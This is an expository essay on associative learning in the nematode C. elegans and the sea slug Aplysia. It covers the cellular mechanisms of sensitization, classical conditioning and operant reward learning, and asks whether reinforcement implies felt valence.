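# Associative learning in nematodes and sea slugs, and whether reinforcement needs felt valence

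## What do reinforcement and valence mean, and why ask a worm and a sea slug?

In associative learning, an animal learns to link one event with another, or its own actions with their consequences. This does not require a large brain. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and the sea slug *Aplysia californica* has about 20,000, and both change their behaviour after encountering harm or food. Biologists have studied both animals for decades because they can often trace such changes to particular cells.

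A pleasant experience tends to make people repeat whatever brought it on, and an unpleasant one tends to make them stop. Some philosophers and scientists of emotion use this tendency to define valence: a state is positive if it strengthens the behaviour that led to it, and negative if it weakens that behaviour. This definition applies to animals that cannot report what they feel, but it seems to include too much. If a change in behaviour is enough, a millimetre-long worm has positive and negative states, and perhaps a short computer program does too. Philosophers call a definition liberal when it includes things that lack the property in question, a usage that goes back to Ned Block's criticism of functionalist theories of mind in the 1970s. The objection that reinforcement is too common to define valence is therefore called the liberalism objection.

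The strength of the objection depends on the meaning of "valence", the usual word for the positive or negative character of a state. Colombetti (2005), in *Appraising Valence*, complains that writers often use the word without defining it and then shift from one meaning to another. At least four notions need separating.

Reinforcement is a change in how likely or strong a behaviour is, caused by what follows or accompanies it. A rat presses a lever, a food pellet drops, and the rat presses more often afterwards. (Many textbooks reserve the word for increases and call the decreases punishment; the wider sense covers both.)

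Behavioural valence, the laboratory sense of the word, is whether an animal approaches or avoids a stimulus. Paul and Mendl (2018), in *Animal emotion*, give the example of *C. elegans*, which uses smell to move towards some things and away from others. These responses can be innate, so an animal can show behavioural valence without having learned anything.

Valence can also mean an internal state that represents something as good or bad for the animal. *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on the Brains blog, gives the example of reward signals that the gut sends to structures below the cortex when sugar and fat arrive. These signals carry information about value, but the eater is not conscious of them. Theorists disagree about the form such a state takes. In *On Valence*, Carruthers contrasts the view that valence is a kind of command ("more of this!") with the view that it represents how good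 or bad something is for the organism, and he prefers the second.

Felt valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a conscious experience. Weir gives toothache as an example in *What It's Like To Be A Worm*, and treats sentience as consciousness and valence together, meaning the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Seeing a brick wall may be a conscious experience that feels neither good nor bad. Nociception, the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, is also distinct from sentience because it can occur with or without pain.

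In ordinary cases, one of these notions can apply without another. Shevlin points out in *Negative valence, felt unpleasantness, and animal welfare* that someone may prefer a house at 17°C without finding 21°C unpleasant, so a preference alone does not reveal a bad feeling. A single cell that swims up a chemical gradient towards food shows behavioural valence without having learned anything. We therefore have to ask separately whether an animal learns, whether it represents things as good or bad, and whether it feels anything.

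### Valence as an inner reinforcer

The philosopher Jesse Prinz makes the most explicit attempt to define valence in terms of reinforcement in *Gut Reactions* (2004), largely by ruling out the alternatives. He argues that pleasantness cannot define valence, because a state that nobody feels is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, while unconscious counterparts of fear are surely negative. Fit with one's goals cannot define it either, because the sound of a breaking window frightens people who were not pursuing any goal of avoiding burglary. Approach and avoidance fail because anger is negative but drives people towards its target, while someone enjoying music has no urge to get closer to it.

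That leaves an idea from animal learning theory. Some stimuli, such as food and pain, reinforce behaviour innately, and almost anything else can come to do so through learning. Reinforcers are so various that, on Prinz's proposal, the brain needs a way of keeping track of them, and it has one in a pair of internal labels that attach to representations of stimuli. The positive label works as a command to get more of something and the negative label as a command to get less. Prinz calls these labels valence markers, or inner reinforcers. An emotion, in his theory, combines a valence marker with a perception of changes in the body. (His "negative reinforcer" is a punisher. Most psychologists use the phrase differently, for the removal of something unpleasant when that removal strengthens a behaviour.)

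Prinz's account of valence markers involves two kinds of learning. Classical conditioning, in which one stimulus comes to change behaviour because it was paired with another, explains how a new stimulus acquires a marker. It does not explain what makes something a marker, since food and pain have theirs from birth. What makes something a marker is its effect on future behaviour. A positive marker makes the behaviour that led to it more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. This is the effect of operant conditioning, in which an action becomes more or less frequent because of its consequence. Prinz's examples involve more than this, because the people in them recall past outcomes and plan around them. A diner identifies the chocolate soufflé as the source of his joy and orders it again, and a filmgoer remembers being bored and skips the director's next film. But Prinz does not state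 that valence requires recall and planning, and if it does not, much simpler animals may have it.

Prinz also denies that valence markers feel like anything, which matters for the liberalism objection. Grief, disgust and betrayal each have their own feel, which he attributes to the bodily perception in each, and in introspection he finds no further feeling that they share. "There is no feeling of unpleasantness; there are just unpleasant feelings," he writes. Pain under morphine is an obvious counterexample, because patients report that they still have the pain but no longer mind it, as if the drug had removed a feeling of badness. Prinz answers that the drug may remove distress, a state with a bodily feel of its own. He admits that introspection is not strong evidence. Still, if he is right, a worm with valence markers would have valence but might feel nothing, and he could accept that result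 without giving up his definition.

Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire separates reinforcement from pleasure even more sharply. According to the review of his *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder holds that a brain signal is a reward signal if it follows the rules of mathematical theories of reinforcement learning. Many of these rules use a prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Pleasure, in his view, is a conscious sensing that one's desires are faring better than expected. He separates the two partly because pleasure is always conscious and reinforcement often is not.

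The objection is stronger against anyone who ties reinforcement to feeling itself. Panksepp (2011) comes close to doing so in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*. He suggests that "reinforcement" is simply our name for how the brain's networks for feeling produce lasting changes in behaviour. He argues that rewards and punishments routinely arouse feelings in humans, so anyone who thinks they train other animals without arousing feelings should explain how. Panksepp had humans and related animals in mind, and worms are only very distantly related to us. But if his suggestion is about reinforcement in general, it should apply to worms too.

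### Four kinds of learning

Whether a simple animal meets any of these definitions depends on how it learns. An animal may behave differently after training for several reasons, so a test for any one kind of learning needs a control that rules out the other explanations.

The simplest is habituation, in which the response to a harmless stimulus weakens as the stimulus is repeated. An *Aplysia* pulls in its gill when touched on the siphon, the fleshy spout through which it expels seawater, but the withdrawal shrinks with repeated touches. To test whether the muscle is merely tired, experimenters apply a strong stimulus somewhere else on the body. *Fear conditioning in invertebrates*, a 2022 review, describes how a single shock to the head brings the withdrawal back, which would not happen if the muscle were fatigued.

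Sensitization is a general strengthening of responses after a strong, usually harmful, stimulus. *Challenges and advanced concepts for the assessment of learning and memory function* notes that one shock to the tail is enough to enhance the slug's gill withdrawal. Control animals receive the same test touches but no shock. The shock does not have to coincide with a touch, but Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has surveyed the evidence on invertebrate sentience, describes the two as paired, which would make the example one of classical conditioning.

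In classical conditioning, an animal's response to a cue changes because the cue is paired with another event, such as a shock or food. The cue, which is neutral or weak at first, is the conditioned stimulus, and the other event is the unconditioned stimulus. Suppose a slug withdraws more strongly from a light touch after a series of touches and shocks. Sensitization alone could produce that result, so a second group receives the same number of touches and shocks, but well apart in time. If the paired group then responds more strongly to the touch than the unpaired group, the difference must come from the pairing.

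Operant conditioning requires another kind of comparison, because rewards can make an animal more active in general. A hungry animal that receives food may move about more, and so perform the rewarded action more often along with everything else. Experimenters therefore compare the trained animal with a yoked control, an animal that receives the same rewards at the same times regardless of what it does. If the action becomes more frequent in the trained animal but not in the yoked one, the increase occurred because the trained animal's rewards depended on the action.

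Even then, an innate response to food can be mistaken for a learned action. Pigeons peck at a lit key that signals food, and Paul and Mendl report that they have trouble withholding the peck even when pecking makes them lose the food. The strictest tests therefore reward opposite actions, because no innate response to food could explain an animal learning both. In one experiment Paul and Mendl describe, guinea pigs learned to turn their heads left or right when a buzzer sounded, then learned the opposite turn when the experimenters reversed the rule.

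Only operant conditioning involves reinforcement in the strict sense. In classical conditioning, the food or shock arrives whatever the animal does, so it cannot favour one action over another. It changes how the animal responds to the cue instead. (Psychologists also say that a shock "reinforces" a cue, which is why the wide definition includes what accompanies a behaviour as well as what follows it.) In operant conditioning, the animal's action produces the outcome, which makes the animal more or less likely to repeat the action. A command to do more or less of something is useful only where this loop exists.

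### The worm, the slug and the argument

*C. elegans* is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long that lives in compost and rotting fruit, where it eats bacteria. The hermaphrodite, the more common sex, has 302 neurons, while a fruit fly has around 140,000. Laboratories adopted the worm because it grows on a dish, reaches adulthood in about three days and has nearly the same nerve cells, in the same places, in every individual. It was also the first animal to have its connectome mapped, meaning all the synaptic connections in its nervous system. Weir describes it as an ideal test case for theories of sentience because researchers can compare a theory's requirements with detailed physiological data.

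*Aplysia* is a marine slug that grazes on seaweed in the shallows off California and can grow longer than a human hand. Researchers study it because its neurons are large. Some are visible to the naked eye and recognisable from one slug to the next, so an experimenter can put an electrode into a known cell, train the animal and see what has changed. Both the slug and the worm also have neuromodulators, chemical signals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond or connect. These signals also take part in learning in mammals.

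Whether these animals challenge a definition of valence depends on what it requires. If approach and avoidance are enough, the worm has valence before it has learned anything. If any learned association is enough, both animals have it, and so does a rat's severed spinal cord, which, as Rethink Priorities points out, can undergo classical conditioning with no connection to a brain. Prinz's definition requires operant conditioning, and *Aplysia* is the better candidate there because experimenters have trained it through the consequences of its own actions. Most of the learning they have found in *C. elegans* is about cues. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* lists nematodes among the animals capable of both classical and instrumental (operant) learning, but only in one sweeping sentence, and Paul and Mendl considered it an open question which invertebrates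 learn instrumentally.

In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2025) defines emotions more narrowly, as states that rewards and punishers elicit while an animal is working towards a goal. He excludes both classical conditioning and habits. To test whether an animal is working towards a goal, researchers make the reward worthless, for example by letting the animal eat its fill, and see whether it keeps working. If it does, the action has become a habit and no longer depends on the value of the goal. Paul and Mendl reported in 2018 that nobody had yet repeated these rat experiments in any other species. Neither the worm nor the slug has passed this test, so neither is a counterexample to Rolls's definition. Rolls adds that emotions, as he defines them, need not be conscious.

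The claim that the two animals feel nothing usually rests on the simplicity of their nervous systems. One much-discussed case is the motivational trade-off, behaviour that balances a reward against a cost. *C. elegans* will cross a strip of aversive copper to reach an attractive odour, depending on how strong each of them is. Many researchers treat such behaviour as evidence of pain in crabs and insects, but critics whom Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain*, cite reply that the worm's mechanism is plausibly too simple to support conscious experience. If that is right, and if it holds for the slug too, an argument follows:

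1. *C. elegans* and *Aplysia* learn by reinforcement.
2. They feel nothing.
3. So reinforcement does not suffice for feeling.

"Reinforcement" must mean the same thing in the first and third lines. Evidence from an animal that has shown only classical conditioning can support conclusions only about classical conditioning, so it would not challenge a theory that defines valence by the consequences of action.

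## How does Aplysia learn to withdraw from harm?

Most of what biologists know about how *Aplysia* learns from harm comes from a single reflex. The slug's gill lies in a cavity on its back, under a fold of tissue called the mantle shelf, which ends in the siphon. When something touches the siphon or the shelf, the siphon, shelf and gill all contract into the cavity. Eric Kandel's laboratory did much of the work on this reflex, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2000 largely because of it. Kandel (2012), in *The molecular biology of memory*, calls it perhaps the animal's simplest behavioural reflex, but he counts five forms of learning that modify it, including habituation, sensitization and classical conditioning.

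### The circuit

The shortest path through the reflex has two neurons. Sensory neurons in the abdominal ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells, send fibres to the skin of the siphon and fire when something presses on it. They connect directly to motor neurons, which make the siphon and gill contract. At the connection, or synapse, the sensory neuron releases a chemical transmitter that excites the motor neuron. The more transmitter it releases, the more the motor neuron fires and the further the gill withdraws.

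Habituation is the simplest case of learning at this synapse. *What We Can Learn from Invertebrate Learning* (Krasne and Glanzman, 1995) reports that five to ten gentle touches at three-minute intervals weaken the withdrawal for up to an hour, and that early experiments traced much of the decline to sensory neurons releasing less transmitter. The synapse that produces the reflex therefore also stores the memory, and Kandel concludes that this kind of learning needs no separate memory neurons.

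The two-neuron path produces only part of the reflex, though textbook diagrams tend to hide this. Antonov, Antonova and colleagues (2003), in *Activity-Dependent Presynaptic Facilitation and Hebbian LTP Are Both Required and Interact*, put its share at about one third of the response in a dissected preparation. The rest comes from motor neurons outside the central ganglia, unidentified sensory neurons, and interneurons, the cells that lie between the sensory and motor sides. Krasne and Glanzman report that when Trudeau and Castellucci silenced almost all of the interneurons in 1992, the excitation reaching the motor neurons fell by more than three quarters. In intact, freely moving slugs, the interneurons that normally drive breathing movements of the gill also produce a large part of the withdrawal. The cellular account that follows is therefore detailed and well supported for one synapse,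 but that synapse does not explain the whole behaviour.

### Sensitization, step by step

A shock to the tail sensitizes the slug to a touch on the siphon, so some signal has to carry the effect from the tail pathway to the siphon pathway.

The signal comes from modulatory neurons that the shock excites. Kandel describes three known classes, the most important of which releases serotonin. These cells end on or near the tips of the sensory neurons, where the sensory neurons release their own transmitter. Serotonin binds to receptors there and switches on adenylyl cyclase, an enzyme that makes the messenger molecule cyclic AMP. Cyclic AMP activates protein kinase A, an enzyme that alters other proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them.

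Some of those proteins control the flow of potassium. Each time a neuron fires, potassium ions leave the cell and end the electrical impulse. After a shock, protein kinase A keeps some of the potassium channels closed, so less potassium leaves and each impulse lasts longer. Calcium enters the tip of the neuron for as long as the impulse lasts and triggers the release of transmitter, so the next touch on the siphon makes the sensory neuron release more transmitter than before. Biologists call this presynaptic facilitation because the change is on the sending side of the synapse.

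Experimenters have tested the chain by triggering its intermediate steps directly. In 1976 Brunelli, Castellucci and Kandel found that serotonin raises cyclic AMP in the sensory neurons, and that injecting cyclic AMP into these cells increases transmitter release without any shock. In 1980 Castellucci and colleagues injected the active part of protein kinase A and got the same result. Each of these molecules is therefore enough to strengthen the synapse.

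The longer impulse was only one of the causes. Krasne and Glanzman describe computer models from the 1980s in which the potassium change alone could not reproduce the facilitation that experimenters had measured. Later experiments showed that serotonin also boosts transmitter release independently of impulse length. Sensitizing shocks also weaken the inhibition that normally cuts short interneuron activity, and this accounts for a substantial part of the stronger response. Twenty years later, Byrne and Hawkins (2015) concluded in *Nonassociative Learning in Invertebrates* that learning in such circuits depends on several mechanisms at several sites.

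### What repeated shocks add

One shock sensitizes the reflex for minutes to a few hours, and a series of shocks sensitizes it for days to several weeks, according to *Transcriptional regulation of long-term memory in the marine snail Aplysia*. Unlike the shorter memory, the longer one requires the neurons to switch on genes and make new proteins.

Much of the evidence comes from a sensory neuron and a motor neuron that researchers grow together in a dish, with puffs of serotonin in place of tail shocks. One puff strengthens the synapse for minutes, while several spaced puffs strengthen it for more than a week. Kandel attributes the difference to how long cyclic AMP levels stay high. After repeated puffs, they stay high long enough for protein kinase A and a second enzyme to move into the cell nucleus. There the two enzymes activate CREB-1, a protein that binds to DNA and switches on particular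 genes. The products of these genes switch on others, which lead the neuron to grow new synaptic connections.

In 1990 Dash, Hochner and Kandel tested the role of CREB-1 by injecting sensory neurons with short pieces of DNA that bind the protein. With CREB-1 bound to this DNA, serotonin still produced the short-term change but not the long-term one. The cells also contain CREB-2, a protein that suppresses the long-term change. When experimenters remove it, a single puff of serotonin, which normally acts for minutes, strengthens the synapse for days and triggers the growth of new connections. How long a slug remembers a shock therefore depends partly on the balance between CREB-1 and CREB-2.

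Under the microscope, the sensory neurons can be seen to have grown more swellings along their fibres after long-term sensitization, and more of the patches where they release transmitter. Krasne and Glanzman report that these additions last more than three weeks, about as long as the synapse stays stronger.

In *Transcriptional Changes Fade Prior to Long-Term Memory for Sensitization*, Rosiles, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found evidence against the standard account, in which some changes in gene activity sustain themselves and so keep the memory going. They gave slugs four rounds of strong shock on one side of the body, half an hour apart, and timed how long the siphon stayed withdrawn after a weak shock to the tail. On the trained side, the average rose from 11 seconds before training to 20 seconds a day later, and was still 16 seconds after five days. The untrained side stayed at about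 11 seconds throughout, so each animal served as its own control. They then compared gene activity in the ganglia on the two sides.

In earlier work the same group had found 1,198 gene transcripts, the RNA copies that cells make of active genes, whose levels clearly differed between the two sides one day after training. By day five none of them met the group's criterion for a clear difference, even in slugs that had forgotten very little, although the slugs still responded more strongly on the trained side. With a looser criterion, 39 transcripts still differed. The method covers only somewhat more than half of the transcripts in the nervous system, so it could have missed a few genes that matter. The group had also already found seven transcripts that stay altered for up to two weeks, well after the slug has stopped responding more strongly. Most likely, gene activity starts the long-term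 memory and something else, perhaps the new synapses, maintains it.

Not everyone accepts that synapses hold the memory. *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization* (2018) reports this effect in slugs that never received the training. An epigenetic engram would be a memory stored in the cell nucleus as lasting changes in how the cell uses its genes. That proposal is hard to reconcile with the 2026 results, since such changes should normally show up as altered gene activity, though a few undetected transcripts might be enough. Where a slug stores a week-old memory of a shock is still unknown.

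### Pairing a touch with a shock

Carew, Walters and Kandel (1981), in *Classical conditioning in a simple withdrawal reflex in Aplysia californica*, asked whether the reflex could also change in response to one particular cue. Their conditioned stimulus was a light touch on the siphon, which produces a weak withdrawal on its own. The unconditioned stimulus was an electric shock to the tail.

One group of slugs received a touch just before a shock on every trial. The comparison groups received touches and shocks well apart in time, touches and shocks at random times, touches alone, or shocks alone. The first group came to withdraw from the touch much more strongly than any other group, so sensitization cannot be the whole explanation. The slugs learned this in fewer than 30 trials and retained it for at least several days.

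Two years later Carew, Hawkins and Kandel ran a stricter version in which each slug served as its own control. They used two cues, one applied to the siphon and one to the mantle shelf, and adjusted them to produce withdrawals of about equal size. In half of the slugs, shock followed the siphon stimulus and the mantle stimulus came at other times. In the other half, the cues were swapped. After 15 trials the slugs withdrew more strongly from whichever cue had preceded the shock, both half an hour and a day later. They also responded somewhat more to the other cue, which the experimenters attributed to sensitization. The gap between the two responses measures what the pairing added, since a general rise in excitability would raise both. In further experiments, a single pairing produced a significant gap.

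The interval between cue and shock matters as much in Aplysia as it does in many mammals. Hawkins, Carew and Kandel varied it and found clear learning when the cue began half a second before the shock, but only marginal learning when it began one second before. They found no learning when the interval was two seconds or longer, or when the shock came before the cue.

There is some doubt about whether to call this classical conditioning. In Pavlov's experiments, a bell made dogs salivate only after training. The slug already withdraws from the touch before training, and pairing strengthens that response. Psychologists call this alpha conditioning, and some do not count it as full classical conditioning. Lukowiak and Colebrook find it unclear which label fits the gill reflex, but they have little doubt that the learning is associative.

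One finding suggests that training changes the form of the slug's response as well as its size. A slug directs its siphon towards the source of a disturbance, which helps it aim its defensive ink. Krasne and Glanzman describe experiments in which a touch towards the front of the body preceded a shock towards the rear. After training, the front touch produced a siphon movement suited to an attack from behind, closer to the response that the shock itself elicits.

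Edgar Walters, a co-author of the 1981 paper, later raised the possibility that the slug does not use this learning in its ordinary life. Damage to a patch of skin makes the sensory neurons of that patch more sensitive, which is useful in an injured animal. Those neurons fire at the moment of injury, just as serotonin arrives. An experimenter who touches one place and shocks another may be triggering the same mechanism in neurons from uninjured skin. The result would still meet the formal definition of classical conditioning, but the mechanism would have evolved to make injured skin more sensitive rather than to learn which cues signal danger. Krasne and Glanzman concede that such arguments are not easy to answer.

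### Why the same signal has different effects

Serotonin from the modulatory neurons reaches the sensory neurons of both the siphon and the mantle shelf. If every sensory neuron receives the same signal, something else must explain why the signal strengthens the paired one more.

In 1983, two groups proposed that a sensory neuron responds more to the serotonin if it has just fired. Hawkins, Abrams, Carew and Kandel tested this on the siphon's sensory neurons, and Walters and Byrne tested it on the tail's. Hawkins and colleagues removed the nervous system with the tail still attached, and made individual sensory neurons fire with an electrode instead of touching the skin. One neuron fired just before each tail shock, while a second fired at other times or not at all. Across 33 experiments, the synapses of the paired neurons grew significantly stronger than those of the comparison neurons.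 In one recording, the paired synapse roughly doubled in strength while the unpaired one weakened slightly. Walters and Byrne independently obtained similar results. This effect is called activity-dependent presynaptic facilitation.

Adenylyl cyclase, the enzyme that makes cyclic AMP, probably explains the advantage of pairing. When a sensory neuron fires, calcium enters the cell and briefly primes the enzyme. If serotonin arrives during that time, the enzyme makes more cyclic AMP than it would with serotonin alone, and the remaining steps are the same as in sensitization but stronger. As this account predicts, impulses lengthen more in paired neurons. A puff of serotonin can replace the tail shock, and the advantage of pairing shrinks when the surrounding seawater contains little calcium.

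The enzyme's response also depends on whether calcium or serotonin arrives first. In experiments described in *Event Timing in Associative Learning*, membranes from *Aplysia* neurons produced more cyclic AMP than with serotonin alone when calcium arrived shortly before serotonin, and less when it arrived shortly after. This would help explain why the slug doesn't learn when the touch follows the shock, although the narrow half-second window in the living animal may have other causes.

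*Comparison of the ionic currents modulated during activity-dependent and normal presynaptic facilitation* starts from a long-standing question in psychology, whether associative and non-associative learning are different in kind. In Aplysia's withdrawal reflex, the two are closely related. On the presynaptic side, classical conditioning is sensitization plus the effect of the sensory neuron's own recent activity.

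### The receiving side of the synapse

For about a decade this looked like an entirely presynaptic process. The main rival explanation was the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron helps to make the receiving neuron fire. Tail shock makes the motor neurons fire, so Hebb's rule could have explained the results. In 1984 Carew, Hawkins, Abrams and Kandel tested this by preventing the motor neuron from firing during training, and the paired synapse still grew stronger. Making the motor neuron fire with an electrode, without a shock, did not strengthen the synapse in this way. They concluded that the learning was not Hebbian.

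Experiments in the 1990s showed that the *Aplysia* sensory-motor synapse undergoes a form of Hebbian strengthening well known from mammals. It was the first invertebrate synapse found to do so, according to *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* This strengthening depends on NMDA receptors on the receiving neuron, which act as a second coincidence detector by letting calcium in when transmitter arrives while that neuron is already electrically excited.

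Antonov and colleagues then tested both mechanisms during learning. They kept the siphon, tail and nervous system connected so they could measure the withdrawal while injecting single cells. In some preparations they injected three to six sensory neurons with a substance that blocks protein kinase A, and in others they injected two or three motor neurons with a substance that binds calcium. Either treatment removed most or all of the advantage of pairing by the last test, 45 minutes after training. Only five to eight sensory neurons and two or three motor neurons carry the response in this preparation, so the injections reached a large share of the relevant cells. The experiment was small, with six to ten animals in each group, but unusually direct.

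The percentage of the learning due to each mechanism cannot be calculated from these results. If the two mechanisms' effects simply added together, blocking one should have left the other's contribution intact. Antonov and colleagues infer that the mechanisms interact, probably through a signal that travels backwards from the motor neuron to the sensory neuron. The timing of the effects may also explain part of the conflict with the 1984 result. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors reduced conditioning only on the later tests, whereas the early cellular studies generally measured synapses within 15 minutes of training.

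In the same experiments, growth of the synapse correlated with growth of the withdrawal at 0.36 in preparations without blockers, so it statistically accounts for about an eighth of the variation between animals. The sensory neurons also fired more in response to the same touch after training, especially after paired training, and this contributed separately. Recordings from one synapse among many are bound to be noisy, so the low correlation is not strong evidence against the mechanism, but it does mean that nobody can yet predict how well a slug has learned by measuring this synapse.

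### A coincidence and a broadcast

The presynaptic mechanism combines a broadcast signal with a local trace. A strong stimulus releases serotonin onto many sensory neurons at once, but the serotonin carries no information about which touch came before the stimulus. Recent firing marks the neurons that the serotonin will strengthen most. In principle, a single modulatory neuron connected to every sensory neuron would be enough to run the system.

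This somewhat resembles Prinz's valence markers, since a common signal for harm in effect becomes attached to whichever cue came just before it. But Prinz's definition concerns the consequences of behaviour, which these experiments did not test, because the shock came whether or not the slug withdrew.

It is also unclear whether the slug learns to expect the shock. In mammals, conditioning depends on how well the cue predicts the outcome, and extra shocks without the cue weaken it. Extra shocks also weaken conditioning in *Aplysia*, and Kandel takes this as a sign that prediction matters more than closeness in time. Krasne and Glanzman are more cautious, because the slugs may simply habituate to the shocks. They also report that slugs learn less about a touch if trained where they have already received shocks, as if the place already signalled the danger. They doubt that the basic cellular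 mechanism produces such effects, and think the effects depend on the surrounding circuit. Activity-dependent facilitation does not compute a prediction error. The effect of place raises the possibility of something like conditioned fear, a wider change of state that the withdrawal reflex alone cannot reveal.

The associative step can occur outside the animal. In a dish containing one sensory neuron and one motor neuron, serotonin strengthens the synapse more, and for longer, if the sensory neuron has just fired. Hardly anyone would attribute pain to two cells in a dish, so finding this mechanism in a living slug is weak evidence that the slug feels the shock. It is equally weak evidence that the slug feels nothing, since cyclic AMP and CREB also take part in memory in mammals, and nobody infers from this that a mouse cannot suffer.

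## How does Aplysia learn from reward?

In the withdrawal experiments, experimenters shocked the slug regardless of what it did. To test whether *Aplysia* also learns from the consequences of its own actions, they used a feeding action that the slug performs unprompted, so they could choose whether to reward it.

### How a slug bites

*Aplysia* eats with its radula, a tongue-like sheet covered in small teeth. In each feeding cycle the radula moves out through the jaws (protraction) and back in (retraction). Evans, Barry and colleagues (2021), in *The Complement of Projection Neurons Activated*, explain that the radula pulls food in if it closes during retraction and pushes food out if it closes during protraction. A slug can therefore eat and reject objects with much the same movements.

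A slug searching for food bites even when there is none. Nargeot and Simmers (2012), in *Functional Organization and Adaptability of a Decision-Making Network in Aplysia*, report that these bites come at unpredictable intervals, in a mixture of ingestion and rejection, with no outside cue to explain the order. The irregularity seems to come mostly from the nervous system itself, because the buccal ganglia, the nerve clusters that control the mouth, keep producing the same irregular mixture after they are removed from the animal. Electrodes on the cut nerves record the commands that the muscles would have received. Researchers call this fictive feeding and count each pattern of commands as they would a bite.

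About 2,000 neurons help control feeding, according to *A computational neural model that incorporates both intrinsic dynamics and sensory feedback*, but a small subset provides most of the control. Nargeot and Simmers list sixteen pairs of identified cells as the core of the network. Of these, B63 and B31/32 start the feeding cycle. Protraction does not occur if an experimenter prevents either from firing, and it begins if an experimenter makes either fire in a quiet preparation. B31 and B32 are also motor neurons for the muscle that pushes the radula forward, as *Activity patterns of the B31/B32 pattern initiators* describes.

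B51, the neuron studied most in research on reward, is not necessary for the cycle and stays silent in many cycles. With enough input, it produces a plateau potential, an all-or-nothing burst of firing that lasts several seconds. These bursts occur during retraction in ingestion patterns. Making B51 burst can cause the ganglia to produce an ingestion pattern, and keeping it silent suppresses such patterns. B51 therefore influences the kind of bite the slug makes more than whether a cycle begins.

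### A touch on the lips, then food

Aplysia can learn to associate a cue with food. Lechner, Baxter and Byrne (2000), in *Classical Conditioning of Feeding in Aplysia*, used a touch on the lips as the conditioned stimulus and food as the unconditioned stimulus. One group received the two together, another received them separately, and a third received food alone. The slugs' biting in response to the touch increased most in the paired group, and the difference lasted at least 24 hours. Because the increase was larger than in the food-only group, feeding alone does not explain it. Cutting the esophageal nerve, which carries signals from the gullet to the buccal ganglia, weakened the learning.

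In the second part of the same study, Lechner and colleagues removed the ganglia from trained slugs and stimulated a nerve from the lips. Ganglia from conditioned animals produced more feeding patterns in response. Mozzachiodi, Lechner and colleagues (2003), in *In Vitro Analog of Classical Conditioning of Feeding Behavior in Aplysia*, then trained isolated ganglia directly, using pulses to the lip nerve in place of the touch and pulses to the esophageal nerve in place of food. Again, only pairing the pulses increased the response. After training, the lip nerve had a stronger effect on B31/32, which start a bite, and on CBI-2, a neuron in another ganglion that can set off feeding.

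A slug has to bite to eat, so every feeding trial in an intact animal includes an action followed by a reward. The behavioural experiment therefore leaves it unclear whether the learning depends on that sequence. Using isolated ganglia also removes this ambiguity, because the nerve pulses arrive whether or not the ganglia have just produced a bite.

### Rewarding the bite

In 2002 John Byrne's laboratory in Houston published the central experiment on operant reward learning in the freely moving slug. To find out what signal the nervous system receives when a bite succeeds, the team first hooked fine wires around a branch of the esophageal nerve and recorded from it while slugs fed. The nerve was almost silent when a slug bit at nothing, but it fired at about 30 impulses a second for about three seconds when a slug took in seaweed. The team could therefore use three seconds of electrical pulses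 at that rate as a substitute for food.

The team deprived slugs of food for three to five days, then implanted the wires. The next day, they put each slug in a glass bowl of seawater flavoured with seaweed, which makes slugs bite more often. In one group, they stimulated the nerve each time the jaws closed after a bite. The yoked controls received the same sequence of stimulations, and a third group received none. Each session had a five-minute baseline, ten minutes of training and a five-minute test without stimulation. The table gives the average number of bites in each five-minute period before the test.

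| Group | Baseline | First half of training | Second half of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stimulation after each bite | 10.5 | 11.4 | 15.1 |
| Yoked control | 15.1 | 11.9 | 10.2 |
| No stimulation | 13.1 | 13.0 | 9.6 |

The baselines did not differ significantly, although the rewarded slugs started lowest. In the test immediately after training, the rewarded slugs bit significantly more than either of the other groups. Chance variation might have brought the three groups closer together, but it would not easily explain why the rewarded slugs went from lowest to highest. The team tested other slugs a day later instead, and the statistics show that every rewarded slug took more bites than every yoked one. The rewarded slugs had received an average of only about 26 stimulations.

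A general increase in activity cannot explain this result, because the yoked slugs received as much stimulation. Earlier experiments that Evans and colleagues cite found that repeated stimulation of CBI-2, without reward, can bias the feeding network towards ingestion for about 20 to 40 minutes. This effect would have appeared in the yoked slugs too, and would have faded long before the next day.

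The experiment also offered the slugs no cue to associate with the stimulation, since conditions in the bowl stayed the same throughout and only the bite preceded the pulses. The team acknowledged that a slug might have sensed sounds or vibrations from the equipment, but considered this very unlikely given its sense organs. The pulses usually produced no visible response at the strength used, so the extra bites were not direct reactions to stimulation.

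The experiment changed how often slugs performed an action they were already performing. The team rewarded only biting, which is already part of feeding, and did not train other slugs to do the opposite, whereas the guinea pig experiment trained both left and right head turns. The results therefore do not show that a slug can learn any action for any reward. In *Operant conditioning using self-stimulation in Aplysia*, Brembs, Wilkinson and colleagues use the term "self-stimulation", which also describes experiments in which rats press a lever to receive electrical pulses in the brain, but those rats learn a new and arbitrary action.

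Natural rewards also work. Slugs bite more often when their bites are followed by seaweed or just its juice, but not when they get the same number of rewards at unrelated times. Two related species, *Aplysia fasciata* and *Aplysia oculifera*, also learn from failure. When they repeatedly take food into the mouth but cannot swallow it, their feeding movements become less effective and they eventually stop responding to the food. This learning also depends on the failure following the attempt to feed.

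### What changes in B51

Byrne's team trained another set of slugs, removed their buccal ganglia and recorded from B51 without knowing which slugs had been rewarded. In the rewarded animals, B51 needed less current to burst. In one matched pair, it needed 6 nanoamperes in the rewarded slug and 14 in the yoked slug. The cell's resting voltage had not changed, but its input resistance had risen, so the same current changed its voltage more. The lower burst threshold and higher resistance make B51 more likely to burst when the network excites it, and so make an ingestion pattern more likely.

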